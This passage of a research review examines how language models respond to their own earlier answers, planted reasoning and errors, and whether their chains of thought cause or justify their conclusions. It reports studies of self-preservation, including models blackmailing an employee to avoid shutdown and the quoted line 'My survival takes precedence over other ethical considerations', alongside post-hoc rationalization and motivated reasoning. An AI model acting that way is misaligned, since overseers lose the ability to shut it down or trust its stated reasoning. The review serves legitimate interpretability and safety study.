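| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 61% |

In the five models that Wang and Koch class as newer, the gap between the model itself and another AI was much smaller, from 5 points in GPT-5.4 to 27 in Qwen 3.7 Max.

The prompt that presented an answer as the model's own began "Note that your previous answer was". To find out which words mattered, the researchers removed "Note that" and "your" separately in four of the models. Overall, "your" had a clear effect and "Note that" did not. Both mattered for GPT-4o, which adopted the position 81% of the time with the full phrase but at most 24% of the time with either part removed. The wording made hardly any difference for the two GPT-5.4 models they tested.

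Khullar and colleagues found almost no effect of stating authorship, but their models had a whole patch to examine. Wang and Koch gave their models only a number on a scale, so much of the new information was whose number it was. A model might also take a reminder of its previous answer as a request to stay consistent.

After being given an argument for their original views, the models kept some of their new positions: 26% for GPT-4o, 47% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 86% for Qwen 2.5. Wang and Koch compare this to human commitment, but their second prompt also repeated the planted position, and that repetition alone may explain why the models kept it. At this stage, it made no clear difference whether the prompt had credited the position to the model.

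### Evidence against an earlier position

Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, challenged models with evidence, whereas Kumaran and colleagues' imaginary adviser gave no reasons. Four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, rated 12 health claims on a seven-point scale. In a second prompt, the researchers restated the model's rating and reasoning, presented an opposing claim and asked for a new rating.

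The supposed source of the opposing claim ranged from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and the evidence from a pilot study with 24 people to a large randomised trial. The researchers numbered both from 1 to 4 and calculated a score they call trust elasticity:

trust elasticity = shift towards the opposing claim / (source level × evidence level)

Average scores were between 0.02 and 0.26 on clearly false claims, such as that 5G networks damage human DNA. Qi and Lerman call this immunity. All four models scored higher on claims that overstated a real effect or were reasonable but too absolute. So having already stated a position didn't stop the models from changing it.

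The score makes models look less responsive to strong evidence than they are. A two-point shift scores 2 when a Reddit user cites a pilot study, but only 0.125 when the World Health Organization cites a large trial. The paper's appendix describes shifts of one to two points towards the clearly false claims when the source was the World Health Organization, and an average near zero hides these shifts.

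The appendix also says models often "backfired" on the absolute claims by moving further from the evidence, while the main results show consistent persuasion. The appendix seems to treat any fall in the rating as resistance, but when the model had accepted the claim, a fall means it was being persuaded.

Every prompt told the model that the earlier rating was its own, so the study can't show whether authorship made the rating harder to change. Each model had also written the opposing claims used against it, which the researchers presented as coming from outside sources. Any preference for a familiar style would therefore have favoured the opposing claims.

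### How this fits with the Putin essays

Cummins and colleagues found that GPT-4o's ratings of Putin followed the slant of an essay, whether GPT-4o or the user had supplied it. This doesn't show whether GPT-4o's own essay shifts the ratings more than a user's does, so the finding may still be consistent with the evidence that models treat their own answers differently.

The texts were also very different. A 600-word essay contains plenty of material that can affect a model's next answer, regardless of who wrote it. A single letter or a position on a scale contains very little, so authorship can matter more. For example, GPT-4o itself usually adopted a bare moral position when the prompt called it the model's own, but rarely when the prompt attributed it to another AI.

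Judging a text is also different from forming an opinion about its subject. A model could overrate the quality of its essay about Putin without rating him more favourably. The bias towards a first answer doesn't require arguments, because Gemma became more confident after seeing just a single-letter answer. This bias is closer to commitment than to self-persuasion, which depends on producing reasons.

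Another experiment by Khullar and colleagues comes closest to testing this with longer opinion texts. Models rated how harmful ready-made essays on ethical questions were. They report that models more often rated the essays as less harmful when the essays were presented as the models' own. But in the paper's averages for each model, only three of the ten models became more lenient, with Claude 3.5 Haiku shifting the most, by 0.74 points. The other seven became harsher, including Gemma 3 27B, which shifted by 2.42 points. The models hadn't written these essays, so the results don't rule out a more consistent effect on essays they did write.

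## Early mistakes and planted steps in long reasoning

An error near the start of a long answer tends to affect the rest of the answer, because it stays in the context window while the model generates what follows. In 2023, for example, GPT-4 wrote that 9,791 was not prime and could be factored into 13 × 751. But 9,791 is prime, and 13 × 751 is 9,763.

GPT-4's mistake began with its first word, "No". Checking by hand whether 9,791 is prime means trying to divide it by each of the 25 primes below 100, but GPT-4 had to choose its first word before writing out any of these steps. After "No", it was natural to say that 9,791 is not prime and then to name its factors. But 9,791 is prime, so once GPT-4 had written "It can be factored into", no numbers it put next could be correct. It could continue accurately only by breaking off and admitting the mistake.

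Researchers then asked GPT-4 in a fresh context whether 9,791 is divisible by 13 and whether it is divisible by 751. It correctly said no both times.

### Claims that a model rejects when asked separately

The example comes from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023). Earlier research had shown that one error in generated text tends to lead to others. Zhang and colleagues were the first to show clearly that these later errors include claims the model can recognise as false.

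The researchers wrote three sets of 500 questions. The first set asked whether a number was prime, and the correct answer was always yes. The second asked whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college. The third listed 12 flights between cities and asked whether a series of flights led from one city to another. The correct answer in both of these sets was always no. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, nearly always began with "yes" or "no". When that answer was wrong, they always went on to justify it. The researchers then started a new conversation with the same model and asked it about the false claim in its justification.

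| Questions | GPT-3.5: wrong answers | GPT-3.5: false claims it later rejected | GPT-4: wrong answers | GPT-4: false claims it later rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 67.8% | 36.9% | 74.8% | 92.5% |
| Senators | 30.6% | 64.1% | 87.0% | 74.3% |
| Flights | 82.0% | 96.6% | 88.4% | 94.3% |

(The paper gives 68.6% for GPT-3.5's rejected claims about senators, but its counts are 98 out of 153, which is 64.1%.)

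GPT-4 got 83% of the questions wrong, far worse than guessing. Every question in a set had the same right answer, and the researchers always took the model's most likely next word, so even a slight lean towards the wrong first word could produce an error nearly every time. The error rates are therefore poor evidence of how often GPT-4 was wrong in general.

The rejection rates are more informative because they show that the models often had the knowledge to avoid their false claims. However, checking a claim is usually easier than producing one. You might know that John P. Hale didn't go to a particular college without being able to name a senator who did. Part of the gap may come from this difference rather than a pull to stay consistent with the first word.

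A second experiment supports the idea that the early commitment matters. When the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the questions, GPT-4's error rate fell from 83% to 4%, and GPT-3.5's from 60% to 9%. The researchers stress that snowballing still occurred in 95% of GPT-4's remaining errors. But GPT-4 made only 58 errors with this prompt, so its number of snowballed answers fell from 1,086 to 55 out of 1,500.

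None of this requires the model to have written the first mistake itself. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier findings that models also make things up when a user's question contains a false assumption, such as "Which linguist invented the lightbulb?" If a user's mistake has the same effect as the model's own, snowballing depends mostly on what the mistake says rather than who wrote it. The experiment can't settle this, because the researchers never put the wrong "No" in the user's turn.

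### What newer models do

Models trained to reason work through a problem before they answer, so they are much less likely to commit to a wrong answer at the outset. But they can still commit to one while reasoning. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) gives an example from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The model was unsure when an AI association had honoured someone and suggested "maybe in 2005". It then made up details to support that date, became more confident as it went on, and gave a wrong answer.

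Larger models don't seem to be safer in this respect. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined 18 models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). In 16 to 47% of their false answers, the model still assigned substantial probability to the right answer when it committed to a wrong one. This share rose with model size. Larger models have learned more, so a larger share of their errors comes from picking the wrong answer when the right one was available.

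In the most recent study, *TuringSpace*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) gave models 125 visual puzzles to solve by clicking and dragging on a screen. The model saw a new screenshot after each action, so it had regular chances to notice a mistake. GPT-6 Astra solved 74% of the puzzles and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3, solved 32%. When Ding and colleagues read the reasoning of open-weight models, they found that the models rarely corrected early false beliefs and instead invented evidence for them. However, they looked at failed attempts, where uncorrected mistakes are bound to be common, and so excluded any case where a model misread the first screenshot, noticed and went on to solve the puzzle.

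### Varying the errors in a model's history

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how a model's earlier mistakes affect its later ones. They gave models a list of 100 common words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn the user named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total and reply with only the new total.

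Suppose "alarm" is worth 88, "coach" −31 and "doubt" −64. The correct running totals are 88, 57 and −7. The researchers scored each step from the model's own previous total, so if a model wrongly replies 58 in the second turn, −6 counts as correct in the third. A mistake therefore doesn't automatically make every later answer count as wrong.

A model fails long tasks more often than short ones even when its accuracy at each step stays the same. With 99% accuracy per step, the chance of getting 100 steps in a row right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. But Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy at each step also fell as the conversation went on. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first step, but in more than half of its runs it made a mistake within 15 turns.

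Accuracy might have fallen because the context was getting longer or because it contained more mistakes. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones they had prepared, and varied how many of these were wrong. The history had the same format and number of turns each time. They then compared accuracy at turn 100:

effect of length = accuracy at turn 1 − accuracy at turn 100 with a correct history

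effect of errors = accuracy at turn 100 with a correct history − accuracy at turn 100 with errors

As a made-up example, a model might score 98% at turn 1, 90% at turn 100 after a correct history, and 60% at turn 100 after a history in which half the answers were wrong. Length would then account for 8 points of the drop and the errors for another 30.

Both effects appeared in the experiment, but larger model size reduced only the first. The largest models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but their accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) reports that self-conditioning gets stronger in larger models.

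A possible reason is that models learn from examples in their context window. The prompt contained worked examples, and a history full of wrong totals acts like more examples, but of incorrect addition. Larger models are better at picking up such patterns. If this explanation is right, the errors should do just as much harm when they come from someone else.

The researchers wrote the wrong totals themselves and put them in the model's turns, so the experiment doesn't test the influence of a model's own mistakes, although it is sometimes described that way. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) reports that none of the earlier papers it reviewed isolates the effect of adding text to a history by comparing it with control text matched for apparent author, role, position and length. Fifteen of them discuss such a control and acknowledge that they lack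 one.

### Why reasoning helped

Versions of Qwen3 that reason before each answer didn't show self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same whether the earlier answers were all correct or all wrong.

It isn't clear what protected these models from earlier errors. Their developer had trained them with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving the task rather than for producing the most likely continuation of a text. But Sinha and colleagues had also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models had less of their earlier text in context for each new calculation. The models' reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers, which suggests they ignored the errors rather than finding and correcting them.

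Telling Google's Gemma 3 models to think step by step did not stop them from making more mistakes after a history of mistakes. The researchers kept the earlier reasoning in the context window in that test because the models stopped reasoning when it was removed. Recent Claude models also keep their earlier reasoning by default, so the result for Qwen3 may not carry over to them.

The researchers tried two other remedies. Asking models to check their previous total before each answer helped Gemma 3 at first, but the checks soon filled its context window, and they made almost no difference to Qwen3. Showing the model only the most recent turns worked better. This suits a running total, where only the latest figure matters, but it would be risky in a task that depends on information from much earlier.

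The task also affects how fast accuracy falls. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), Qwen3 models of the same sizes kept a counter correctly under conditions where the running total had failed. The counter only required adding one each time, while the total required looking up a number of up to two digits and adding it.

GPT-5 reasons before it answers, but errors may still affect it in more complicated work. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) reports that it solved 90.9% of mathematics tasks when it used a code tool without errors and 61.5% when there was at least one error. This comparison exaggerates the effect of errors, because they are more common on hard problems, which the model is less likely to solve anyway. However, the paper's controlled tests confirm that an error left in the history can influence what a model does next.

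### Planting a bad start

A wrong total is easy to plant because it is only a number. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) planted whole passages of reasoning. They prepared four types of unhelpful thought for questions from mathematics, science and programming. One question gave some values of a polynomial p and asked for p(8). The correct answer is 3/56.

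| Type of thought | Example | Could models identify it as unhelpful? | Effect when planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | Filler about breaking the problem down, with no working | Yes, most easily | Smaller drop in accuracy |
| Irrelevant | Working for a question about photosynthesis | Yes | Severe drop |
| Misdirecting | Working for a similar polynomial and p(6) | Mostly | Severe drop when planted in full |
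| Incorrect | Working for the right question that arrives at 1/9 | Poorly | Severe drop |

To test identification, the researchers showed a model the question and the thought and asked it whether the thought was helpful. To test recovery, they put the same thought at the start of the model's own reasoning and let the model continue. The main tests used five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1.

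Without planted text, all five models answered more than 70% of the questions correctly. In the worst case, a planted thought eliminated 92% of a model's original accuracy. Irrelevant thoughts were among the most harmful, even though the larger models identified them almost perfectly when asked. Zhang and colleagues found the same gap between producing a false claim and judging it.

Full-length thoughts are an especially hard test because they can end with a final answer, leaving the model little to do except repeat it. But accuracy also fell when the researchers planted only the first 10% of an irrelevant thought, which normally stops well before any answer. In this test, the smallest model did 1.3 times as well as the largest. Two other model families showed a similar pattern, with larger models recovering no better than smaller ones, or even worse. The pattern faded as the planted text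 got longer.

Yang and colleagues read 30 successes and 30 failures by the 70-billion-parameter model after these short irrelevant openings. In 16 of the successes, the model noticed during its reasoning that it was working on the wrong question. In nine others, it returned to the right question only when writing its final response, and in the remaining five it got the answer by luck. In 28 of the failures, the model carried on with the planted topic. It stopped to reconsider at least once in 29 of the failures, but only to check a step within the wrong problem. Phrases like "wait" are therefore poor evidence that a model is reconsidering its whole approach.

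Adding "But wait, let me think again" to the planted text raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points after incorrect and full misdirecting thoughts, but models still reached at most about half their normal accuracy. A general instruction to look for and correct mistakes changed almost nothing.

The researchers also planted harmful requests in a model's reasoning while it worked on a harmless question. The smallest model in each family was the least likely to comply. When similar requests came in the user's message instead, the larger DeepSeek models resisted more than the smaller ones. Where a text appears can therefore change how models of different sizes respond to it, although the two versions also differed in wording and in whether there was a harmless question to return to.

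### Why another study found good recovery

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They had nine open reasoning models solve problems, then changed the reasoning at one of five points between 10% and 90% of the way through. In some cases they inserted a false step or an invented mathematical fact, and in others random characters or text from Wikipedia. The model continued from each changed version eight times, and passed if at least five of the eight answers were correct.

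In most cases the models recovered almost every time. Early changes did more damage than late ones. Larger models recovered better, whereas Yang and colleagues found that larger models recovered worse from short irrelevant openings.

The studies are compatible because the models started from very different positions. After most of von Recum and colleagues' changes, a model still had all its own sound reasoning up to the altered step. Yang and colleagues gave models no reasoning except the planted thought, so the only reminder of the real problem was the user's question. Von Recum and colleagues also kept only problems that all nine models had already solved. This helps attribute failures to the change, but it leaves out the problems on which a model might be least able to spot a false step.

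One of their changes comes close to testing whether authorship matters. Another model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, reworded the reasoning up to a certain point in a way meant to preserve its meaning, and accuracy fell. But the rewording also removed expressions of doubt such as "let me check", which seem to help models correct themselves. The drop may come from losing these expressions rather than from the unfamiliar style itself.

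Recovering from random characters, unrelated text and false steps also made the reasoning more than 200% longer in some cases. A model with a tight output limit might reach it before getting back to the right answer.

### How often models correct themselves unaided

Experiments with planted errors don't measure how often a model corrects its own errors. Studies of what reasoning models write after their first answer suggest that the models rarely correct their own errors at that stage.

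*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) studied two open models that often check their work after giving an answer. DeepSeek-R1 fixed five wrong answers, but all five fixes involved only formatting. QwQ fixed none and changed three correct answers to incorrect ones. Most of the checking repeated the earlier reasoning.

*First Try Matters* (2025) found a similar pattern in eight reasoning models. Whether the final answer was right depended strongly on whether the first one was. The models also spent a larger share of their reasoning reconsidering their answers on easy problems than on hard ones, because they reached a first answer sooner on the easy ones.

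Later attempts within the same chain of thought may be worse at correcting errors than the first. *FoE* (2026) added prompts that pointed to an early error and sorted the responses into true corrections, refusals to correct and "fake" corrections. In later attempts, true corrections became less common, while refusals and fake corrections became more common. If models often fail to fix an error after a hint, they are unlikely to do better without one.

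However, these studies miss every mistake that a model corrects before its first answer. If a model writes that 17 × 6 is 112, corrects this to 102 two lines later, and then gives the right result, the studies record a correct first answer and no correction. The errors that remain at the first answer are mostly ones the model has already failed to detect, so low correction rates at that point are expected.

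How often models correct their own mistakes unaided is still unknown, because measuring it would require finding every mistake in ordinary reasoning and tracking what happened to it. Yang and colleagues considered doing this but decided against it because mistakes are hard to detect, or even define, in the middle of a chain of thought. On the best available evidence, models recover well from a single false step in a problem they can solve, but rarely overturn an answer once they have reached it.

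### Disowning a planted word

A model might find planted text easier to abandon if it could tell that the text wasn't its own. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested several of Anthropic's Claude models to see what this judgement depends on. The user showed the model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but Lindsey forced the answer to be a random word, such as "bread". When the user asked in the next turn whether the model had meant to say that or had said it by accident, the models typically called it an accident.

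Lindsey then repeated the test while adding to the model's internal activity a pattern that normally appears when it is about to talk about bread. When Lindsey added the pattern while the model was processing the original sentence, before the planted word, Claude Opus 4.1 was more likely to say that it had meant "bread". It also made up reasons for having thought of the word.

Across 50 combinations of sentence and word, adding the matching pattern after the planted word didn't have a similar effect, and neither did adding patterns for unrelated words. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effects among the models tested.

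A model has no separate memory of writing a text, but it doesn't need one to notice a planted answer. When it processes a question, the numbers it computes already contain some information about what it is likely to say. These numbers are the same whether the model then answers or someone plants an answer, so the model can compare them with the words that follow. If the planted words are what the model would have said anyway, it has no mismatch to detect.

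G. and Lindsey found more direct evidence of this comparison in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They asked it to "think of a food" and planted an opening about haggis in its answer, which the model later reported as planted. They then replaced the numbers stored for the user's question with those from a request to describe haggis, without changing the text. Across five topics, the model had put the probability that the opening was planted at 56 to 99%. After the swap, this fell below 1% in four topics and to 16% in the fifth. The swap worked even after the model had finished its answer, so the model seems to make the comparison only when it has to judge whether the opening was planted.

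Researchers disagree about whether to call this introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that behaviour alone can't show that a model is reporting on its internal states, because it may be responding to superficial cues. Lindsey's experiment provides more than behavioural evidence, because it changes the model's internal activity while keeping the text the same. Even so, the added pattern might just make the sentence seem to be about bread. "Bread" would then look like a reasonable answer, whether or not the model had stored anything like an intention to say it.

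### Rejecting planted text without recognising it

Disowning a text is different from resisting its influence. Besides detection rates, Wang and colleagues measured whether models returned to their usual preference after the researchers had planted text favoring the opposite one. The choices were trivial, such as between independent and blockbuster video games, and each model had already given the same answer to seven wordings of the question.

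After planted reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference 48.6% of the time. In about half of these cases Wang and colleagues found that it still took the planted reasoning for its own when they asked. The reverse was common when they planted the first 25 or so words of the answer itself. In 28% of those trials Claude identified the words as foreign but had gone along with them anyway. (It couldn't accept planted text in its hidden reasoning, so the researchers put a passage marked as thinking in its visible answer.)

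Rewording the planted reasoning helped Anthropic's models detect it but had little consistent effect on whether they followed it. Whether the text went against the model's preference mattered more. This is partly true by definition, because a model that "resists" text supporting its own preference has to abandon that preference. Still, the result suggests that models often return to their usual answer because they have a stable tendency to give it, rather than because they recognize that someone else wrote the argument against it.

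Judgements of authorship also depend on things that have little to do with who wrote the text. In a separate test with long coding tasks, Gemini models and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned almost all the work, including most of the successful work it had done.

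## Reasoning that serves a conclusion already reached

A stable preference can survive a planted argument against it, and it can also shape the arguments a model writes for itself. A model might settle on an answer while it processes the question and then write reasoning that leads there. In that case the reasoning follows from the answer instead of causing it, and the model hasn't persuaded itself of anything. The two possibilities are:

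question → reasoning → answer

question → answer → reasoning

A model's written reasoning may look the same whether it led to the conclusion or the model had already reached it. For example, a model asked which of two cities is further north may have the answer at once and still write a paragraph comparing their latitudes.

A model might reach a conclusion first and then write reasoning to support it. This doesn't explain the Putin essays or debates with assigned sides, because the researchers chose those conclusions. But it could explain chains of thought, where the model reaches its own conclusion. If the reasoning grows more confident as it goes on, the model may be persuading itself, or it may be gradually stating a decision it had already made.

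### Stopping the reasoning early

If the reasoning produces the answer, a model made to answer halfway through its reasoning should often give a different answer. Lanham and colleagues tested this in 2023 by cutting chains of thought short or adding mistakes to them, and found that larger models' answers sometimes didn't depend on the reasoning. Models have changed a great deal since then, but researchers still use both methods.

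In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried three ways of predicting the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B at many points in each chain of thought. They made the model answer immediately, trained a probe (a small program that reads information from a model's internal activity), and used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check whether the text so far had arrived at an answer.

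On a set of mostly factual questions, the first two methods predicted the final answer well from the start, long before Gemini could find it in the text. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. The researchers measured the difference between the probe's rate of improvement and Gemini's. A difference near zero means that the answer became detectable in the text about as quickly as in the model's internal activity. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the factual questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For gpt-oss-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the text lagged behind the internal activity on the science questions too.

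Whether the model reaches its answer before or after reasoning therefore seems to depend on whether it needs the reasoning. Backtracking and other signs of reconsidering appeared almost only in responses where the probe showed a large shift in the likely answer, but they did not reliably coincide with the shift.

A model that would answer B if stopped a tenth of the way through its reasoning may not have settled on B. It might spend the rest of the reasoning checking B, and might have dropped it if the check had failed. To find out whether it would have, researchers have to alter the reasoning text.

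### Changing a step

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that Google's Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly and altered one step of its reasoning, such as by changing a number or inserting a confident claim that a wrong option was right. They then deleted everything after that step and let the model continue.

| Questions | Normal accuracy | Wrong answers after an altered step |
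|---|---|---|
| Mathematics word problems | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning tasks | 57.9% | 40.9% |

On the word problems, Gemma usually carried on as if the altered step weren't there. This comparison mixes two things, because Jia and Mu altered numbers in the word problems and inserted verbal claims in the other two sets. When they swapped the methods, verbal claims led to wrong answers in only 6.5% of cases on the word problems, while altered numbers did so in 64.5% of cases on a hard arithmetic task. Difficulty mattered far more than the type of change. (The 40.9% may be too high, since human readers rejected the label in 40% of one group of these errors.)

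A model can also follow reasoning it doesn't need. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, gave five small models yes-or-no questions on four topics. For each model and topic, they took 50 correct answers and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations, this changed at most 20% of the answers. Replacing the reasoning with a misleading argument changed more than half of every model's answers on one topic, spotting anachronisms in sentences about history, although reasoning helped most of the models little or not at all on that topic.

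The two explanations are therefore compatible. A model can have an answer before it starts to write and still change it if the text supports a different one. In ordinary use the text rarely supports a different answer, because the same model writes it and tends to produce reasoning that fits its initial answer.

### Writing the rest again

A step that a researcher has altered may not show how the model's own sentences affect its answer. Resampling avoids this problem by having the model regenerate a sentence and everything after it many times. The researcher then compares the outcomes with and without the original idea. *Thought Anchors* (2025) used this method on problem-solving and found that sentences about planning or uncertainty affected the answer more than calculations or recalled facts did.

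*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) applied resampling to a fictional scenario in which a model can blackmail an employee to avoid being shut down. Four open models sometimes did so, after writing sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". A model may make the same point again after such a sentence is removed, so the researchers kept resampling until the idea no longer came back. Self-preservation statements disappeared after about one to four attempts, faster than any other type of statement.

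Removing the idea of survival from the whole chain of thought hardly changed the outcomes. The difference was between 0.001 and 0.003 on a measure that is zero when two sets of outcomes are identical. Sentences in which the models planned the blackmail had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements about survival were mostly justifications added to a decision that had other causes. That seems right for the statements themselves, but the prompt still described the shutdown each time, so the threat may have influenced the models even when they didn't write about it.

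The researchers also inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt. Handwritten sentences had little effect, but sentences that the model generated at that point in the text had much more, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. The difference probably depended on how well a sentence fitted the surrounding text rather than on who wrote it, because sentences that the same model had written in other chains of thought worked no better than the handwritten ones.

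Another experiment tested whether reasoning can carry a bias from one prompt to another. The researchers gave a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was B. For each of 40 questions where the hint worked, they picked a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then pasted longer and longer portions of this reasoning into a prompt without the hint, and had the model finish the reasoning 100 times from each point.

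The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as the pasted portion got longer, with no single sentence accounting for most of the increase. The bias also affected what the model left out, since it wrote "Wait" 30% less often in its reasoning when it had seen a hint.

This is strong evidence that written reasoning can change an answer as well as report one. The second prompt gave the model no other reason to favour B. The size of the effect is harder to judge, because the researchers chose chains of thought that ended in the hinted answer, and the last few sentences may state it outright. The rise in the earlier portions is therefore more informative. The result shows an effect of the reasoning's content, but not whether it matters that the model wrote it, since nobody put the same reasoning in a user's message for comparison.

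### Reading the answer before the reasoning starts

Cox and colleagues also trained probes to find a model's answer in its internal activity just before it wrote the first word of reasoning. The probes' AUROC was above 0.9 (1 is perfect) on most combinations of model and topic. It was lowest on logic questions, at 0.69 to 0.88. Reasoning improved the models' accuracy most on those questions, so the models probably worked out more of those answers while writing.

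The researchers then added the pattern for the opposite answer to the models' internal activity, which often flipped the answer. The reasoning changed too. In one example, a model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, a false premise that supported its new answer.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found similar results when models had to decide whether to use a software tool. Their probes, applied before any reasoning, scored above 0.9 for both models on both sets of tasks, and these predictions matched the ones at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time. Adding or subtracting the pattern for using a tool changed 7% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and task.

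For example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the model's only tool was a volume control. Normally it replied that it couldn't play music. With the added pattern, it reasoned that the user might want to hear the song and that the available function was the volume control, so it should set the volume to 100.

Both teams kept adding the pattern while the model was writing, so it could have affected the reasoning, the final answer or both. The flipped decisions show that adding the pattern can change the decision, but they don't show that the model's state before the first word had already fixed it.

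Decisions about refusing dangerous requests seem to form especially early. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained probes on the first token of reasoning in four open models to predict whether the model would refuse, and the probes scored between 0.84 and 0.95. When the researchers stopped the reasoning a fifth of the way through and sampled several final responses from that point, the responses nearly always agreed. The text often seemed to weigh both sides and change direction, but about 74% of these apparent changes came when the outcome was already almost certain.

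Still, a probe can predict a decision that the model hasn't made yet. It might detect how dangerous a request looks, which would predict refusal even if the model decided later. Ri and colleagues compared their probe with one given only the first word of the reasoning, so they didn't test how well the request alone predicts the decision.

*Why2Speak* (2026) makes that comparison for a model that has to decide whether to intervene. Before the model reasoned, a probe of its internal activity predicted the decision little better than the input text alone did. After the reasoning, the probe scored 0.976. With reasoning switched off, a probe at the same place in the prompt scored 0.997, compared with 0.621 from the text alone. The model seems to have formed its decision during the reasoning when it could reason first, and immediately when it couldn't.

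Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, come closest to studying this question together with authorship. They gave three small open models multiple-choice questions with a hint. The hint was an expert's opinion, a tag in the prompt that marked an option as correct, or an answer planted in the model's own earlier turn. Models switched to the hinted option most often with the planted answer and least often with the tag. A probe applied before the reasoning started was about as good at identifying these switches as GPT-5-nano was after reading the whole chain of thought.

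However, after the planted answer, the user asked the model to explain its reasoning, while the other prompts told it to think step by step. Asking a model to explain an answer encourages it to defend that answer, so the larger effect may come partly from the difference in wording.

### When changes of belief are predictable

The martingale property, which rules out predictable changes of belief, gives another way to look for reasoning that favours an existing conclusion, without access to a model's internal activity. He and colleagues tested it with a regression, which fits a straight line through the results from many questions:

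change in belief = β₁ × starting belief + β₀ + error

The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score, which should be about zero for a sound reasoner. A positive slope means higher starting beliefs tend to rise more, or fall less, than lower ones.

Suppose a model considers four claims, with these invented results:

| Starting belief | Belief after reasoning | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.14 | −0.06 |
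| 0.40 | 0.38 | −0.02 |
| 0.60 | 0.62 | +0.02 |
| 0.80 | 0.86 | +0.06 |

The average change is zero, so an average would miss the pattern. To get the slope, we multiply each change by the distance of the starting belief from the mean of 0.5, add up the results and divide by the sum of the squared distances:

β₁ = (0.018 + 0.002 + 0.002 + 0.018) / (0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09) = 0.04 / 0.20 = 0.2

Each extra 0.1 of starting belief therefore predicts a change 0.02 higher. The slope alone can miss predictable changes. If every belief rose by 0.1, the slope would be zero, although anyone could predict the change. A full test of the martingale property would also check whether the intercept, β₀, is zero.

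With chain of thought, the average slope for decisions about conference papers was 0.086, between the averages for forecasting and for the forum posts. Random errors in scoring the starting beliefs can't explain why the slopes were mostly positive, because such errors push the slope down. If the first score is too high by chance, the belief will seem to fall afterwards.

He and colleagues also tried to change the slope through instructions. Across all set-ups, the slope averaged 0.082 when they told models to stick to their initial view, 0.075 without instructions and 0.072 when they asked for critical thinking. These differences are well within the margins of error. The three negative slopes with chain of thought are harder to explain, because they all came from models told to stick to their initial view about a paper, which should have produced some of the highest slopes. Some models may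 have started so close to 0 or 1 that they could hardly move further in the same direction, but the result is still a reason for caution about what the score measures.

Having a copy of the model argue the other side didn't reliably solve the problem either. None of the 18 slopes differed significantly from zero in forecasting debates, but all 18 were positive in debates about papers, 11 of them significantly.

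The researchers linked larger slopes to less accurate forecasts, measuring accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25. On their fitted line for chain of thought, a slope of zero went with a score slightly better than 0.25, and a slope of 0.04 with a score slightly worse. They found no such relationship for decisions about papers and attributed this to noise in the real acceptance decisions.

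A positive slope could mean that the model gradually persuaded itself or that it gradually disclosed an answer it already had, because the slope depends only on the belief that the text expresses. If a model has its answer from the start but begins cautiously and ends confidently, the expressed belief will move towards its initial leaning even though the answer never changed. Boppana and colleagues found that text lagged behind internal activity in this way on factual questions. Scoring forced answers at each step would better distinguish the two explanations.

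### A preference learned in training

All these effects depend on text in the context window or on preferences the model already had. Training can create a new preference, and clearing the context doesn't remove it because training changes the weights and therefore p(y | x) itself.

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, used training to study motivated reasoning, in which someone builds a case for a conclusion they already prefer, stressing what supports it and playing down the rest. They trained Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct to prefer one kind of answer, then gave it written principles that called for the opposite. They did this in five settings:

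| What training rewarded | What the principles asked for |
|---|---|
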